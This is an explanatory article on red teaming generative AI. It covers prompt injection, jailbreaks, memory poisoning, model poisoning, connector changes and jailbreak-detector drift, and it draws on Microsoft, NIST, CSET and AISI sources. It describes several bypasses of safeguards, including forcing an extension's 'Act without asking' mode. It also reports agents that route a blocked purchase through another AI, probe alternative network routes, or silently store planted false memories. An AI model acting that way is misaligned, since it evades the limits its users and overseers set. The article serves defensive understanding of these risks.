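# Red Teaming Generative AI When Systems and Attacks Keep Changing

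## What is AI red teaming, and what is an attack surface?

AI red teaming means attacking an artificial intelligence system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before other people exploit them. The attackers, called the red team, may be employees, hired specialists, volunteers or programs. Most of the work now concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, and especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A red-teamer might try to persuade a chatbot to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, or hide a command in a document to see whether a model that reads it follows the command. The team then reports what worked so that the owner can fix the weaknesses.

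A system's attack surface is roughly everything an attacker could reach. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The attack surface of a chatbot that is not connected to other tools or data may be little more than the text box and the replies, while that of a model that reads email and opens files is much larger.

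### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. The term became popular in the United States through Cold War simulations, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* (2023), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The RAND Corporation ran such simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States.

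Computer security borrowed the idea. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. In June 1997 the agency played the enemy in an unannounced Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. After September 11, 2001, the practice spread through government, and it grew to include breaking into buildings and deceiving staff as well as intruding into networks.

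Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. At first, the team looked for conventional security holes and for evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. Generative models widened the team's work. Microsoft wrote in August 2023 that dozens of security and responsible-AI experts had spent hundreds of hours probing its Bing chat service before release, in addition to earlier red teaming of GPT-4, the OpenAI model it used. The company has since sought outside help through an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts, which Siva Kumar (2026) announced in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*.

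Members of the public red-teamed AI models in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers counted 2,244 participants, who tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. In one of the 20 challenges, a participant named Ben Bowman tricked a chatbot into revealing a (fake) credit card number that it was supposed to keep secret, according to Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023). Another challenge was to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, wrote for the White House science office that the event had shown external red teaming could work for AI at scale. The office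 had helped design the contest, and the organisers were still analysing the results at the time.

### An email assistant and a hidden instruction

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant, a language model that can read messages, search company files and send replies. Such a system is an agent, a model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code shell. A stranger emails an employee. Most of the message is an ordinary enquiry, but part of the text, which the employee may never notice, tells the assistant to find the customer list and send it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the new mail, the assistant reads the stranger's message along with the rest. If it treats the planted text as an order, it sends out the customer list without the stranger having to log in to anything.

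This is a prompt injection: instructions hidden in content a model reads, such as an email or web page, that turn it against its user's wishes. The attack works because of the way language models take in text. The developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's message all reach the model in one stream of words, and no separate channel marks some of them as commands and the rest as mere data. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, likens the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. (NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly, and its name for the hidden-content kind is "indirect prompt injection".)

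A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. An example would be the employee coaxing the assistant into drafting a fraudulent letter. The user is the attacker and the likely victims are other people, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually among the victims. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still follow the stranger's planted text, because forwarding a file is routine office work.

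A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse or hijacking. The company could train the assistant to ignore commands that arrive in mail, run a filter over incoming messages, or require the employee's approval before any file goes to an outside address. The approval rule can prevent the loss even after the model has been fooled, provided the employee reads what they approve.

Red teams commonly measure how well the safeguards hold by reporting an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches their goal. The rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts attempts or tasks. If the red team sends the same malicious message 100 times and the assistant leaks the list five times, the success rate is 5% per attempt. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who sends the message to the same assistant 20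 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### What an attacker can reach

Anyone who knows the address can send messages to the assistant's inbox, so the attack surface includes message text, attachments and calendar invitations. It also includes shared files, any web pages the assistant opens, and whatever the employee types. Data can get out through the send function or in the text of a reply. Every new tool the company connects adds to the attack surface.

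NIST sorts attacks by the kind of control the attacker needs. Query access lets an attacker put questions to the model. Resource control lets them change documents or web pages that the model will read while it is running. Training data control lets them add or alter some of the examples the model learns from. Model control lets them change the model's internal parameters, for instance because the developer has released them openly. The stranger in the example needs only resource control, and sending an email is about the easiest way to get it.

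So a red team that only types into the assistant's chat window will miss the stranger's route. This is one reason Microsoft tests at two levels. Testing the base model shows early how people might misuse it and what its limits are, while testing the finished application covers everything around the model. For Bing chat, that meant the whole search experience.

### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

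Microsoft's red team breaks each attack down into five components. The table applies them to the email assistant.

| Component | Meaning | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or complete application under test | The assistant, with its access to mail and files and its power to send |
| Actor | The person whom the red team imitates, hostile or innocent | A stranger who knows an employee's address |
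| Tactics and techniques | The steps of the attack and the methods used for each | Reach the model by email, hide commands in the message, use the send function to take data out |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model does not reliably separate commands from data, and files can leave without approval |
| Impact | The harm that results | An outsider obtains confidential customer data |

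Distinguishing weaknesses from techniques helps with repairs. A filter that catches the stranger's exact wording blocks one technique but leaves both weaknesses in place, so a reworded message may get through. The actor component is also useful, because the same system and weaknesses can produce a failure when nobody means any harm. For example, a colleague might forward an old thread in which a manager asked someone to send the customer list to an auditor, and the assistant might act on that request. Microsoft includes such failures in AI red teaming and considers this a difference from traditional security red teaming, which focuses on malicious adversaries.

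In a guide to red-teaming tools, CSET recommends that designers write a "threat model" before testing starts, covering the system, its privileges, the people involved, the vulnerability and the consequences. One of its examples is a company email assistant that follows hidden instructions. The threat model defines which tests are in scope and what counts as a harmful result. Without it, two teams could both report that they had red-teamed the same assistant, even though one looked for data leaks and the other for offensive replies.

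### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A safety benchmark is a set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the responses. Its makers decide beforehand which harms to look for. Benchmarks are good for comparing models because the same test can be run on any number of them. A red team has the more open-ended task of finding harms, or routes to harm, that nobody has listed yet. A benchmark for the email assistant might consist of 500 stored messages with planted instructions, scored by how many the assistant obeys. A red-teamer might notice that the assistant also reads calendar invitations, which are missing from the stored set, and attack through those.

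Red teaming and benchmarking inform each other. Risks that Microsoft's team found in Bing chat, for example, were then measured systematically, which is how a discovery becomes a benchmark item. However, software sold or shared as a red-teaming tool often works as a benchmark. CSET evaluated 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a model. Some, such as NVIDIA's Garak, come with a ready-made set of prompts and a fixed threat model. Others, such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, provide software for running tests but leave testers to supply the attacks. Ready-made sets are convenient, but they can miss attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation or that appeared after the set was made.

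Penetration testing is a related and more familiar practice in computer security, in which an organisation hires people to break into its systems and report how they did it. Microsoft observes that in penetration testing, using the same technique on the same input at two different times generally produces the same result. A tester who gets in through a faulty login page can show engineers the fault, then repeat the steps after the repair to check that it worked. Generative models, however, are probabilistic, so the same prompt can fail on the first attempt and succeed on the second. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe or that a repair worked, and red teams have to repeat each attack and count how often it succeeds.

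Fixing an AI system also differs from fixing traditional software. A programmer can often repair a faulty login page by changing the code, but no single line of code causes a language model to follow instructions in a stranger's email. Microsoft recommends several layers of defence, including classifiers that flag harmful content, standing instructions that guide the model's behaviour, and limits on how far a conversation can drift. It also found that AI systems change faster than traditional software, since developers may rewrite the standing instructions whenever they receive feedback. It therefore advises multiple rounds of red teaming.

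### A loosely used term

CSET complained in 2023 that people used the term "red teaming" both too narrowly and too broadly. Some equated it with writing clever prompts, like those the DEF CON contestants wrote. CSET thought this was closer to stress-testing software than to cybersecurity red teaming, in which a team emulates a real attack. It also pointed out that this narrow definition ignores theft of the model, corruption of its training data, and all the AI systems that take no written prompts. Others used "red teaming" as a synonym for AI testing in general. On this account, a regulator who requires red teaming without defining it lets companies decide for themselves what the requirement covers.

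When researchers, officials and company staff met at a CSET workshop in December 2024, the definition of AI red teaming was still "fuzzier" than the one in cybersecurity, and participants acknowledged that there were no best practices (CSET, 2025). Most agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, but some practitioners dispute even that, and under NIST's definition such methods are only "often" part of it. The line between red teaming and capability elicitation, or testing a system to learn what it can do, was particularly unclear. For the email assistant, elicitation would measure how well it can find a given file among thousands, while a red team would test whether a stranger can make it do so.

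Majumdar and colleagues would also widen the term, but for a different reason. They see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds the system, and they criticize current practice for focusing on flaws in existing models. At the design stage, their kind of red team might have asked whether the email assistant needed the ability to send files. Leaving that ability out would have made the attack impossible. But if "red teaming" can mean design reviews, elicitation or attacks, readers learn very little from a statement that a product "was red-teamed".

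Cybersecurity is the older field, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares it with AI red teaming, notes that it has established tools and methods and formal procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities. AI red teamers are still writing down their methods. For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a poster for DEF CON 34 in 2026, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners and found that testing and reporting were still inconsistent. The practitioners agreed that a report should give the threat model, the details of the method, the harms that testers elicited and information that helps with repairs. In October 2026 the security project OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, which divides the work into eight phases, including mapping the attack surface.

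Readers of red-team reports can also misinterpret the results. CSET warns that people often take a company's promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. Red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness, but not that it has none. If a team spends a week attacking the email assistant and never gets the customer list, it has learned only that those people, using those methods, failed against that version. CSET calls such a result a snapshot and expects the outcome to change when the model, its safeguards or the team's members change.

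## What makes the attack surface change?

An AI system's attack surface changes when its model gains an ability, when it accepts a new type of input, or when someone connects it to more data and tools. New safeguards also change it, because attackers can target them. The attack surface can also change long after a product's launch, when people discover flaws in the ordinary software around the model.

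Several of these changes came up in findings from July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in four ways within about ten days. Their targets were a browser assistant that accepted fake clicks, an agent memory that one email could corrupt, a model that a researcher had poisoned with a few training examples, and the "connectors" that link chatbots to other services. Constantin's headline called the flaw "the same one" each time. Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of the article, describes the flaw as a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. That explanation fits the memory and connector findings but fits the poisoned model less well, since a model that writes insecure code can do harm without seeing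 anyone's private data.

### A map of an agent

In their survey *SoK*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe an agent as a loop. The agent plans, selects a tool, runs it and records what happened, then repeats these steps until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. The loop takes in text from emails, web pages and documents, and produces actions. They advise developers to treat the incoming text as hostile and to check the model's output as they would untrusted code, before anything executes it.

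The table lists ways an attacker can get in, sorted by stage of the pipeline and based on research from 2023 to 2025. It gives an example of each for the email assistant from the previous section.

| Entry point | Example for the email assistant | Where an attack can persist |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and content | A stranger's message with hidden instructions | The session |
| Document indexing | A planted file that enters the company's search index | The index |
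| Document retrieval | A search that returns files the employee has no right to see | Not applicable |
| Tools | A send function that accepts any address | The agent's workspace |
| Online services | An access token that permits more than the assistant needs | The token |
| Memory | A false note about the employee | The memory |
| Other agents | A forged message from a supplier's assistant | The network of agents |
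| Supply chain | A plug-in that someone has tampered with | The channel for updates |

Real attacks often pass through more than one entry point. For example, a malicious web page might lead the model to misuse a tool, which might then write a file that a second tool later reads. Such chains are hard to detect because each step can look harmless by itself.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose a measure of how far an attacker has to go. Draw the agent as a graph, with an arrow wherever one stage can influence the next. Let U be the set of untrusted inputs and P the set of privileged actions, such as sending a file. The "privilege-escalation distance" is the length of the shortest path from any input in U to any action in P:

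PED = min dist(u, p), over all u in U and p in P

In the email assistant, a stranger's message influences the model and the model operates the send function, so the distance is two. If the employee has to approve outgoing files, the distance rises to three. The distance doesn't reflect every change. Connecting ten more sources of untrusted text gives the attacker many more places to start, but the shortest path stays the same length. A careful approval and a careless one also count the same unless the analyst assigns them different weights.

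### New abilities

An encoding attack can work only if the model understands the encoding. Two examples are base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and ASCII art, which makes pictures out of typed characters. Larger models are often better at understanding both, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of the work of Microsoft's AI red team. A large model may therefore follow malicious instructions in base64 that a small one cannot read. The team calls the small model "capability constrained" and thinks testing it with advanced encoding attacks would probably waste resources. Upgrading to a larger model may make those tests necessary, even if nothing else in the product changes.

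Languages can also give attackers a way in. In one operation, the Microsoft team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to identify a system's internal functions. It then used hidden instructions to get the model to write a script that ran those functions, and executed the script to extract private user data. But a new language does not always bring a new weakness. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, their refusals carried over surprisingly well, even though the later training that shapes such behaviour was only in English. Testers have to find out which languages a model can read and whether its safeguards work in each of them.

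Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following users' instructions. They suggest that this may also make models more susceptible to jailbreaks, which are themselves carefully written instructions. They don't report jailbreak success rates by model size, so this explanation is plausible but not measured. If it is right, developers face a trade-off, because following instructions is much of what makes a model useful.

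New abilities also create new harms. The same team was concerned that recent models might be more persuasive than older chatbots, so it tested whether one could run scams. The testers jailbroke the model, gave it persuasion techniques and connected it to speech software so that it could hold a conversation. This produced a working prototype of an automated scammer. Existing safety benchmarks would have been of little help because the harm was so new.

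### New input types

A model that accepts images has a second channel for instructions, and its safety training may not cover both channels equally. In another of the Microsoft operations, the red team tested whether a vision language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text, would produce content that could aid illegal activities. The model usually refused requests made in the text prompt, but it often complied when the testers laid the malicious instructions over an image as visible text.

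Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the weakness to insufficient safety training. They report no counts and do not name the model, so the case does not establish that images are generally the weaker channel. But it does show that refusals in one channel are poor evidence about another, since a team that tested this model only with typed prompts would have judged it much safer.

Agents that operate a browser also use a page's appearance as input. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets the Claude model act in a user's browser, bases decisions on text, interface elements and screenshots, according to CyberScoop. Researchers at the security company LayerX removed the interface's labels and indicators around sensitive information, then prompted Claude to share files with an outside server. A filter that searches for malicious wording cannot detect a missing label, so testers have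 to consider what an attacker could remove from the screen as well as what they could add.

### New connections

Microsoft's red team assumes that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that it will output any private information in that input. Under these assumptions, connecting a model to a perfectly secure service can still be dangerous. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* describes three things that a connection can add: untrusted data that may carry a prompt injection, sensitive data that an attacker may want, and actions that the agent can take.

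The simplest change to the attack surface is a new document. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun review research that includes attacks in which a few planted documents steered the answers to particular questions. A planted document can go unused until someone asks a question that retrieves it, so testers need to know who can add to the collection.

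Tool owners can also change their tools after a customer has approved them. Chatbots reach services such as Slack and Google Drive through connectors, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of presenting tools to a model. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, by the security company PromptArmor, tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found changes in 931 of them (37%). Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32, and the new ones included tools for editing and deleting messages. Twenty-one connectors that had been entirely read-only gained tools that could create, edit or delete content, and some of the new tools could send emails.

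The nine-minute figure covers the whole collection. Over six weeks it works out at about 6,700 changes, or fewer than three per connector, which is less alarming than it sounds. PromptArmor also sells a service that monitors such changes, and the changes it lists are product updates, not attacks. Still, the company found that they rarely came with a notification or a new request for consent. An administrator who approved a connector in May because it could only read data might not have known if it could do more by July.

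Tool descriptions also affect the attack surface, because a model reads them to decide when to use a tool. PromptArmor counted 1,127 rewritten descriptions. An attacker who controls a description can hide instructions in it, which is called tool poisoning. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) also uses the term for "rug pulls", in which a harmless tool turns malicious after the user has approved it. Automatic updates could bring such a change to customers quickly. AWS's *Amazon Quick adds new tool settings and Model Context Protocol (MCP) sync* (2026) announced that the company's connectors would update to match new tools and descriptions on outside servers. The same release let administrators disable individual tools and let connector owners require consent before a tool runs.

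An agent may also be connected to other agents, sometimes without its user realising. Many connectors pass work to another model, as the title of PromptArmor's *2 in 5 connectors call external AI* indicates. One agent's safeguards do not apply to the next. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports a test by the security company Zenity in which safeguards stopped OpenAI's browser agent from completing a purchase on Amazon. The agent then asked Amazon's own shopping assistant to complete the purchase, and the assistant did.

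Attacks might also spread between agents. In an article on Mondaq, a law firm describes its assessment of an unnamed consumer assistant. Using only the chat window, the testers gained full control of the computing environment the agent ran in. They then had the agent write an email with hidden instructions designed to hijack any other agent that read it. The firm presents this as a proof of concept for a worm, a program that spreads from one victim to the next, and does not describe any spread among real users.

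### Calendar, browser and memory

To see how connections add up, suppose the company's email assistant starts with access only to mail and files. An attacker who hijacks it can leak confidential material or send false messages in the employee's name.

The company first adds a calendar. Outsiders can now reach the assistant through invitations, and other attendees can edit the details of shared events. An attacker could get the assistant to reveal where the employee will be, or to move and cancel meetings. The consequences may be worse if the assistant has other powers. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity demonstrated a calendar invitation that took over a PC in about five seconds through Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) explains that this was possible because Comet could read and write files on the computer. Perplexity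 has since fixed the flaw.

Adding a browser next expands the assistant's inputs to include the text, images and layout of web pages, and any files it downloads. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* points out that a browser agent inherits every session in which its user is logged in. Browsers normally prevent code on one website from reading data on another, but an agent that works across tabs can carry information between them. A hijacked assistant could now make purchases or post messages from the employee's accounts, or download malicious software.

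Some harms become possible only when a system combines two features. Zenity found that Claude's browser extension could log in to accounts protected by multi-factor authentication by waiting for the one-time codes to arrive by email. This required access to email to get the codes and a browser to use them.

Finally, the company gives the assistant a memory so it can keep notes about the employee between sessions. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could plant a false note in an agent's memory. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the note, did not reveal this in its visible reply, and behaved differently because of the note in a later session. One planted claim was that the user's daily limit for money transfers had risen to $10,000.

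The researchers trained a model to write these emails by having it practise on a copy of a typical agent, so the attacker never needed to contact the victim's agent beforehand. In 56 new test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against the open-source agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Sonnet 4.6. According to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), these results come from background runs, in which the agent checks mail on a schedule and may not message its user at all. The attack generally succeeded less often when the user was there to see the reply. The tests also began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not measure how many such emails a spam filter would stop.

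Web pages, like email, can plant false information in an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later in an unrelated task. Because the agent's first reply may look entirely normal, a red team has to inspect what the agent stored and then start a fresh session to see whether it affects later behavior.

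The table shows the running totals of inputs and harms as the assistant grows. The last column multiplies them, since any text that reaches the model might in principle trigger any harm.

| Feature | New untrusted inputs | New possible harms | Total inputs | Total harms | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and files | Messages, attachments, shared files | Leaked material, false messages | 3 | 2 | 6 |
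| Calendar | Invitations, edits by attendees | Revealed movements, altered meetings | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Browser | Page text, images and layout, downloads | Misused accounts, intercepted login codes, malicious software | 8 | 7 | 56 |
| Memory | Stored notes | False facts that affect later sessions | 9 | 8 | 72 |

Dividing the inputs more finely would give different numbers, and not every combination will work in practice. But the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features, rising from 6 to 72 after three additions. Memory adds only one input, yet it may be the most troublesome addition, because a message from any of the other eight inputs could leave something in it.

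### New safeguards

Safeguards are made of software and text, which can have faults. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a measure meant to reduce one risk may introduce others. Even a sound safeguard gives attackers something new to study, and they may find a way to switch it off.

Claude for Chrome had a series of such problems in 2026. In the spring, LayerX found that other browser extensions could give the assistant any instructions, a flaw it called ClaudeBleed. Anthropic released a patch with permission prompts for sensitive actions. According to AI Central, LayerX got past the patch within three hours by forcing the extension into its "Act without asking" mode, which skips those prompts.

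Anthropic also restricted outside callers to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) judged this a real improvement because an attacker could no longer choose the words that Claude received. However, three of the tasks read the user's email, latest document or calendar. Manifold Security found that another extension could start these three by faking a click, because Claude for Chrome limited which tasks could be requested but did not check whether a person had really clicked.

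The Hacker News unpacked the extension and confirmed the fault in version 1.0.80, which was current in July. The attack needs a separate, malicious extension that can already run scripts on Claude's website, and by default the user still has to approve the task. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 with that default and 9.6 with "Act without asking" switched on. Anthropic had closed Manifold's report, saying the ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem, and had not released a fix by July 14. Because the bug was in the Claude extension, the attack worked whichever model the user selected, and a red team that tested only the model's resistance to hidden instructions would have missed it.

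Safeguards can also fail because the agent can change them. In the law firm's assessment on Mondaq, the assistant's safety rules were in ordinary text files that the agent's own account could edit. After the testers deleted the rules, the agent became even more willing to help plan attacks. Other barriers did not stop it for long. When one route to the outside network failed, the agent tried several others on its own, apparently because its developers had configured it to be resourceful. This is one firm's account of one product, and the firm performs such assessments for clients, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Still, a mail server that refuses to send files to unknown addresses seems harder to bypass than a written rule the assistant can rewrite.

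Security products for agents can also add tools. GoPlus AgentGuard, a connector that Anthropic listed in June 2026, offers tools for scanning an agent's add-on skills, judging its actions and managing a registry of what to trust. Anyone testing an agent with this connector would want to know whether a hidden instruction could make the agent change the registry. Anthropic's *GoPlus AgentGuard* (2026) doesn't mention this happening, but it warns that Anthropic does not control which tools developers make available.

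### Ordinary software around the model

Some attacks on AI products don't depend on how the model behaves. Microsoft's red team examined a generative AI service that processed video and found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. The old version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. An attacker who uploaded a specially made video file might have reached the service's internal resources and gained greater privileges. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access.

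Prompting would never have uncovered this flaw. It also shows that an attack surface can grow while a product stays the same, because a component that seemed safe at launch becomes a known weakness once somebody finds a flaw in it. Testers therefore need a list of the components and their versions, including the software that turns models into agents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks that could let an attacker run their own code.

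Models and datasets can carry attacks into this software. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reported a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for running AI models. Just loading a malicious model could run an attacker's code, even with the setting that was supposed to prevent this. The following month Hugging Face, the company behind the library and a large site for sharing models and datasets, disclosed a break-in that began when a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processed uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. Hugging Face emphasised that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack, but trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* argues that the flaws in the processing software mattered more.

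A downloaded model is itself a component, and it is unusually hard to inspect. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download. Ten malicious training examples were enough to make it reliably write code with a serious security hole, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

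Specialists can take apart a conventional program of doubtful origin to learn what it does. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can yet do the same for a model, though it also says there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several properties that can help reveal hidden malicious behaviour in a model, which the company describes as groundwork for a practical scanner. Until such scanners are reliable, a red team that finds nothing wrong with a downloaded model cannot rule out a backdoor that its tests never triggered.

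## How quickly do attacks and defences go out of date?

Particular attacks and the filters that catch them can go out of date within months, but the weaknesses those attacks exploit have lasted for years. Few studies record when these changes happen. Two of the most useful sources are a ten-month collection of jailbreaks from 2023, which shows how a defence becomes less effective as attacks change, and the UK AI Security Institute's records of how long its experts take to break new models.

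### A detector left alone for nine months

Many chatbots rely on a jailbreak detector, a smaller model that checks each prompt and determines whether to block it. A company can retrain a detector much more often than the large model it protects. But the detector learns from old examples, so it becomes less accurate under distribution shift, when the prompts it receives change over time.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month of data and then tested it on later months without updating it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, when set to wrongly block one harmless prompt in 1,000.

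The neglected detector still caught about 19 in 20 jailbreaks, which may be good enough for a shop's customer service bot but is less reassuring for a model that could help someone make a weapon. All the jailbreaks in the collection were universal, meaning a user could attach almost any harmful request to them, so many people can use a single one that gets past the detector.

The paper describes its data as real user interactions, but about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated. They come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of the site and drew ten a day, imagining two kinds of user. Novices choose whatever is popular, while experienced users choose whatever is gaining votes. The probability of drawing jailbreak i is

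P(i) = φᵢ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ)

where m is the number of jailbreaks on the site that day. For a novice, φᵢ is the jailbreak's net votes, vᵢ. For an experienced user it is the rate at which those votes are rising, dvᵢ/dt. Negative values count as zero. Each draw had an even chance of following either rule, and the researchers then attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak.

The other 900 jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked them by hand. The 5.5% figure partly reflects assumptions about how people choose among 76 texts. Real traffic may contain many more one-off variations, which could make a detector go out of date faster or slower than it did in this study.

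### Retraining without human labels

To keep the detector up to date without the expense of having people label new prompts every week, Piet and colleagues tried letting it label the prompts itself. People labelled only the first month's prompts. Each week after that, the detector classified the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data, treating its labels as correct. They then retrained the detector on everything collected so far and used the new version for the following week.

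Over the whole period, the self-trained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while the one that never changed missed 4.2%. The self-trained detector did as well as one retrained every week on human labels, even though it learned only from its own labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. A new jailbreak usually looked enough like earlier ones for the previous week's detector to catch it, and training on that example then helped the detector catch the next variation.

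Self-training fails when the detector starts with too little data or waits too long between updates, because it then mislabels some new prompts and trains on those wrong labels. The table shows how many jailbreaks each version missed when the researchers allowed it to block three harmless prompts in 1,000.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Jailbreaks missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
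| One month | Never | 31 |
| One month | Weekly, on its own labels | 2 |
| One month | Weekly, on human labels | 2 |
| One week | Never | 45 |
| One week | Weekly, on its own labels | 27 |
| One week | Monthly, on its own labels | 44 |
| One week | Every two months, on its own labels | 45 |
| One week | Every two months, on human labels | 4 |

With only a week of labelled data, retraining every two months was no better than never retraining. With a full month of labelled data, retraining monthly seemed to be enough. In the last month of the collection, detectors retrained weekly and those retrained monthly both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks. The researchers ran most of these variations only once, so differences of a few jailbreaks per 1,000 mean little.

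The researchers also tried to save money by retraining the detector on only the half of the data it was least sure about. The retrained detector caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, about the same as one that had never been retrained (98.0%). They concluded that the easy examples help keep the detector from learning its own errors.

Self-training also fails against attacks that look nothing like earlier ones. Piet and colleagues tested this with GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that search for text that breaks a model's refusals. Neither appears in the 2023 collection. The self-trained detector caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts.

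### Looking for new kinds of attack

For such cases the researchers built a second system, called active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does rather than what it looks like. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the monitor uses a language model to separate the jailbreak from the request attached to it. It then attaches the jailbreak to ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a universal jailbreak.

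The monitor needs no training data, and its performance did not decline over the ten months. It caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts, four to five times as many as the self-trained detector. On the 2023 jailbreaks it did worse than the detector, catching 95.9% of those that produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts.

The detector can miss an effective jailbreak if the attached request is too mild to produce a harmful answer. It doesn't count jailbreaks that work for only one request, and it has difficulty separating the parts of a prompt when some of the text is nonsense, as it often is in automated attacks. It also wrongly flags about 1% of harmless prompts, so a service that receives a million of them would have about 10,000 false alarms a day. The researchers therefore suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could add any new type of jailbreak to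 the detector's training data.

The study covers only single-message jailbreaks that people wrote by hand in 2023. It leaves out attacks that take place over a conversation, which may change at a different pace. It also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or try to evade it. An adaptive attacker, who revises a jailbreak until the detector lets it through, would not have to wait nine months. The attacker might also try to corrupt a self-trained detector by sending it misleading prompts to learn from.

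### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how hard a model is to break by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The Institute defines this as a jailbreak that works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, in the newer one. But the Institute had still jailbroken every system it had tested.

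The expert broke the older model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the newer model. Much of the increase may therefore come from the switch from looking up an attack to inventing one. That switch can happen only once, so the figure is not a growth rate. It also compares just two models, which the Institute does not name.

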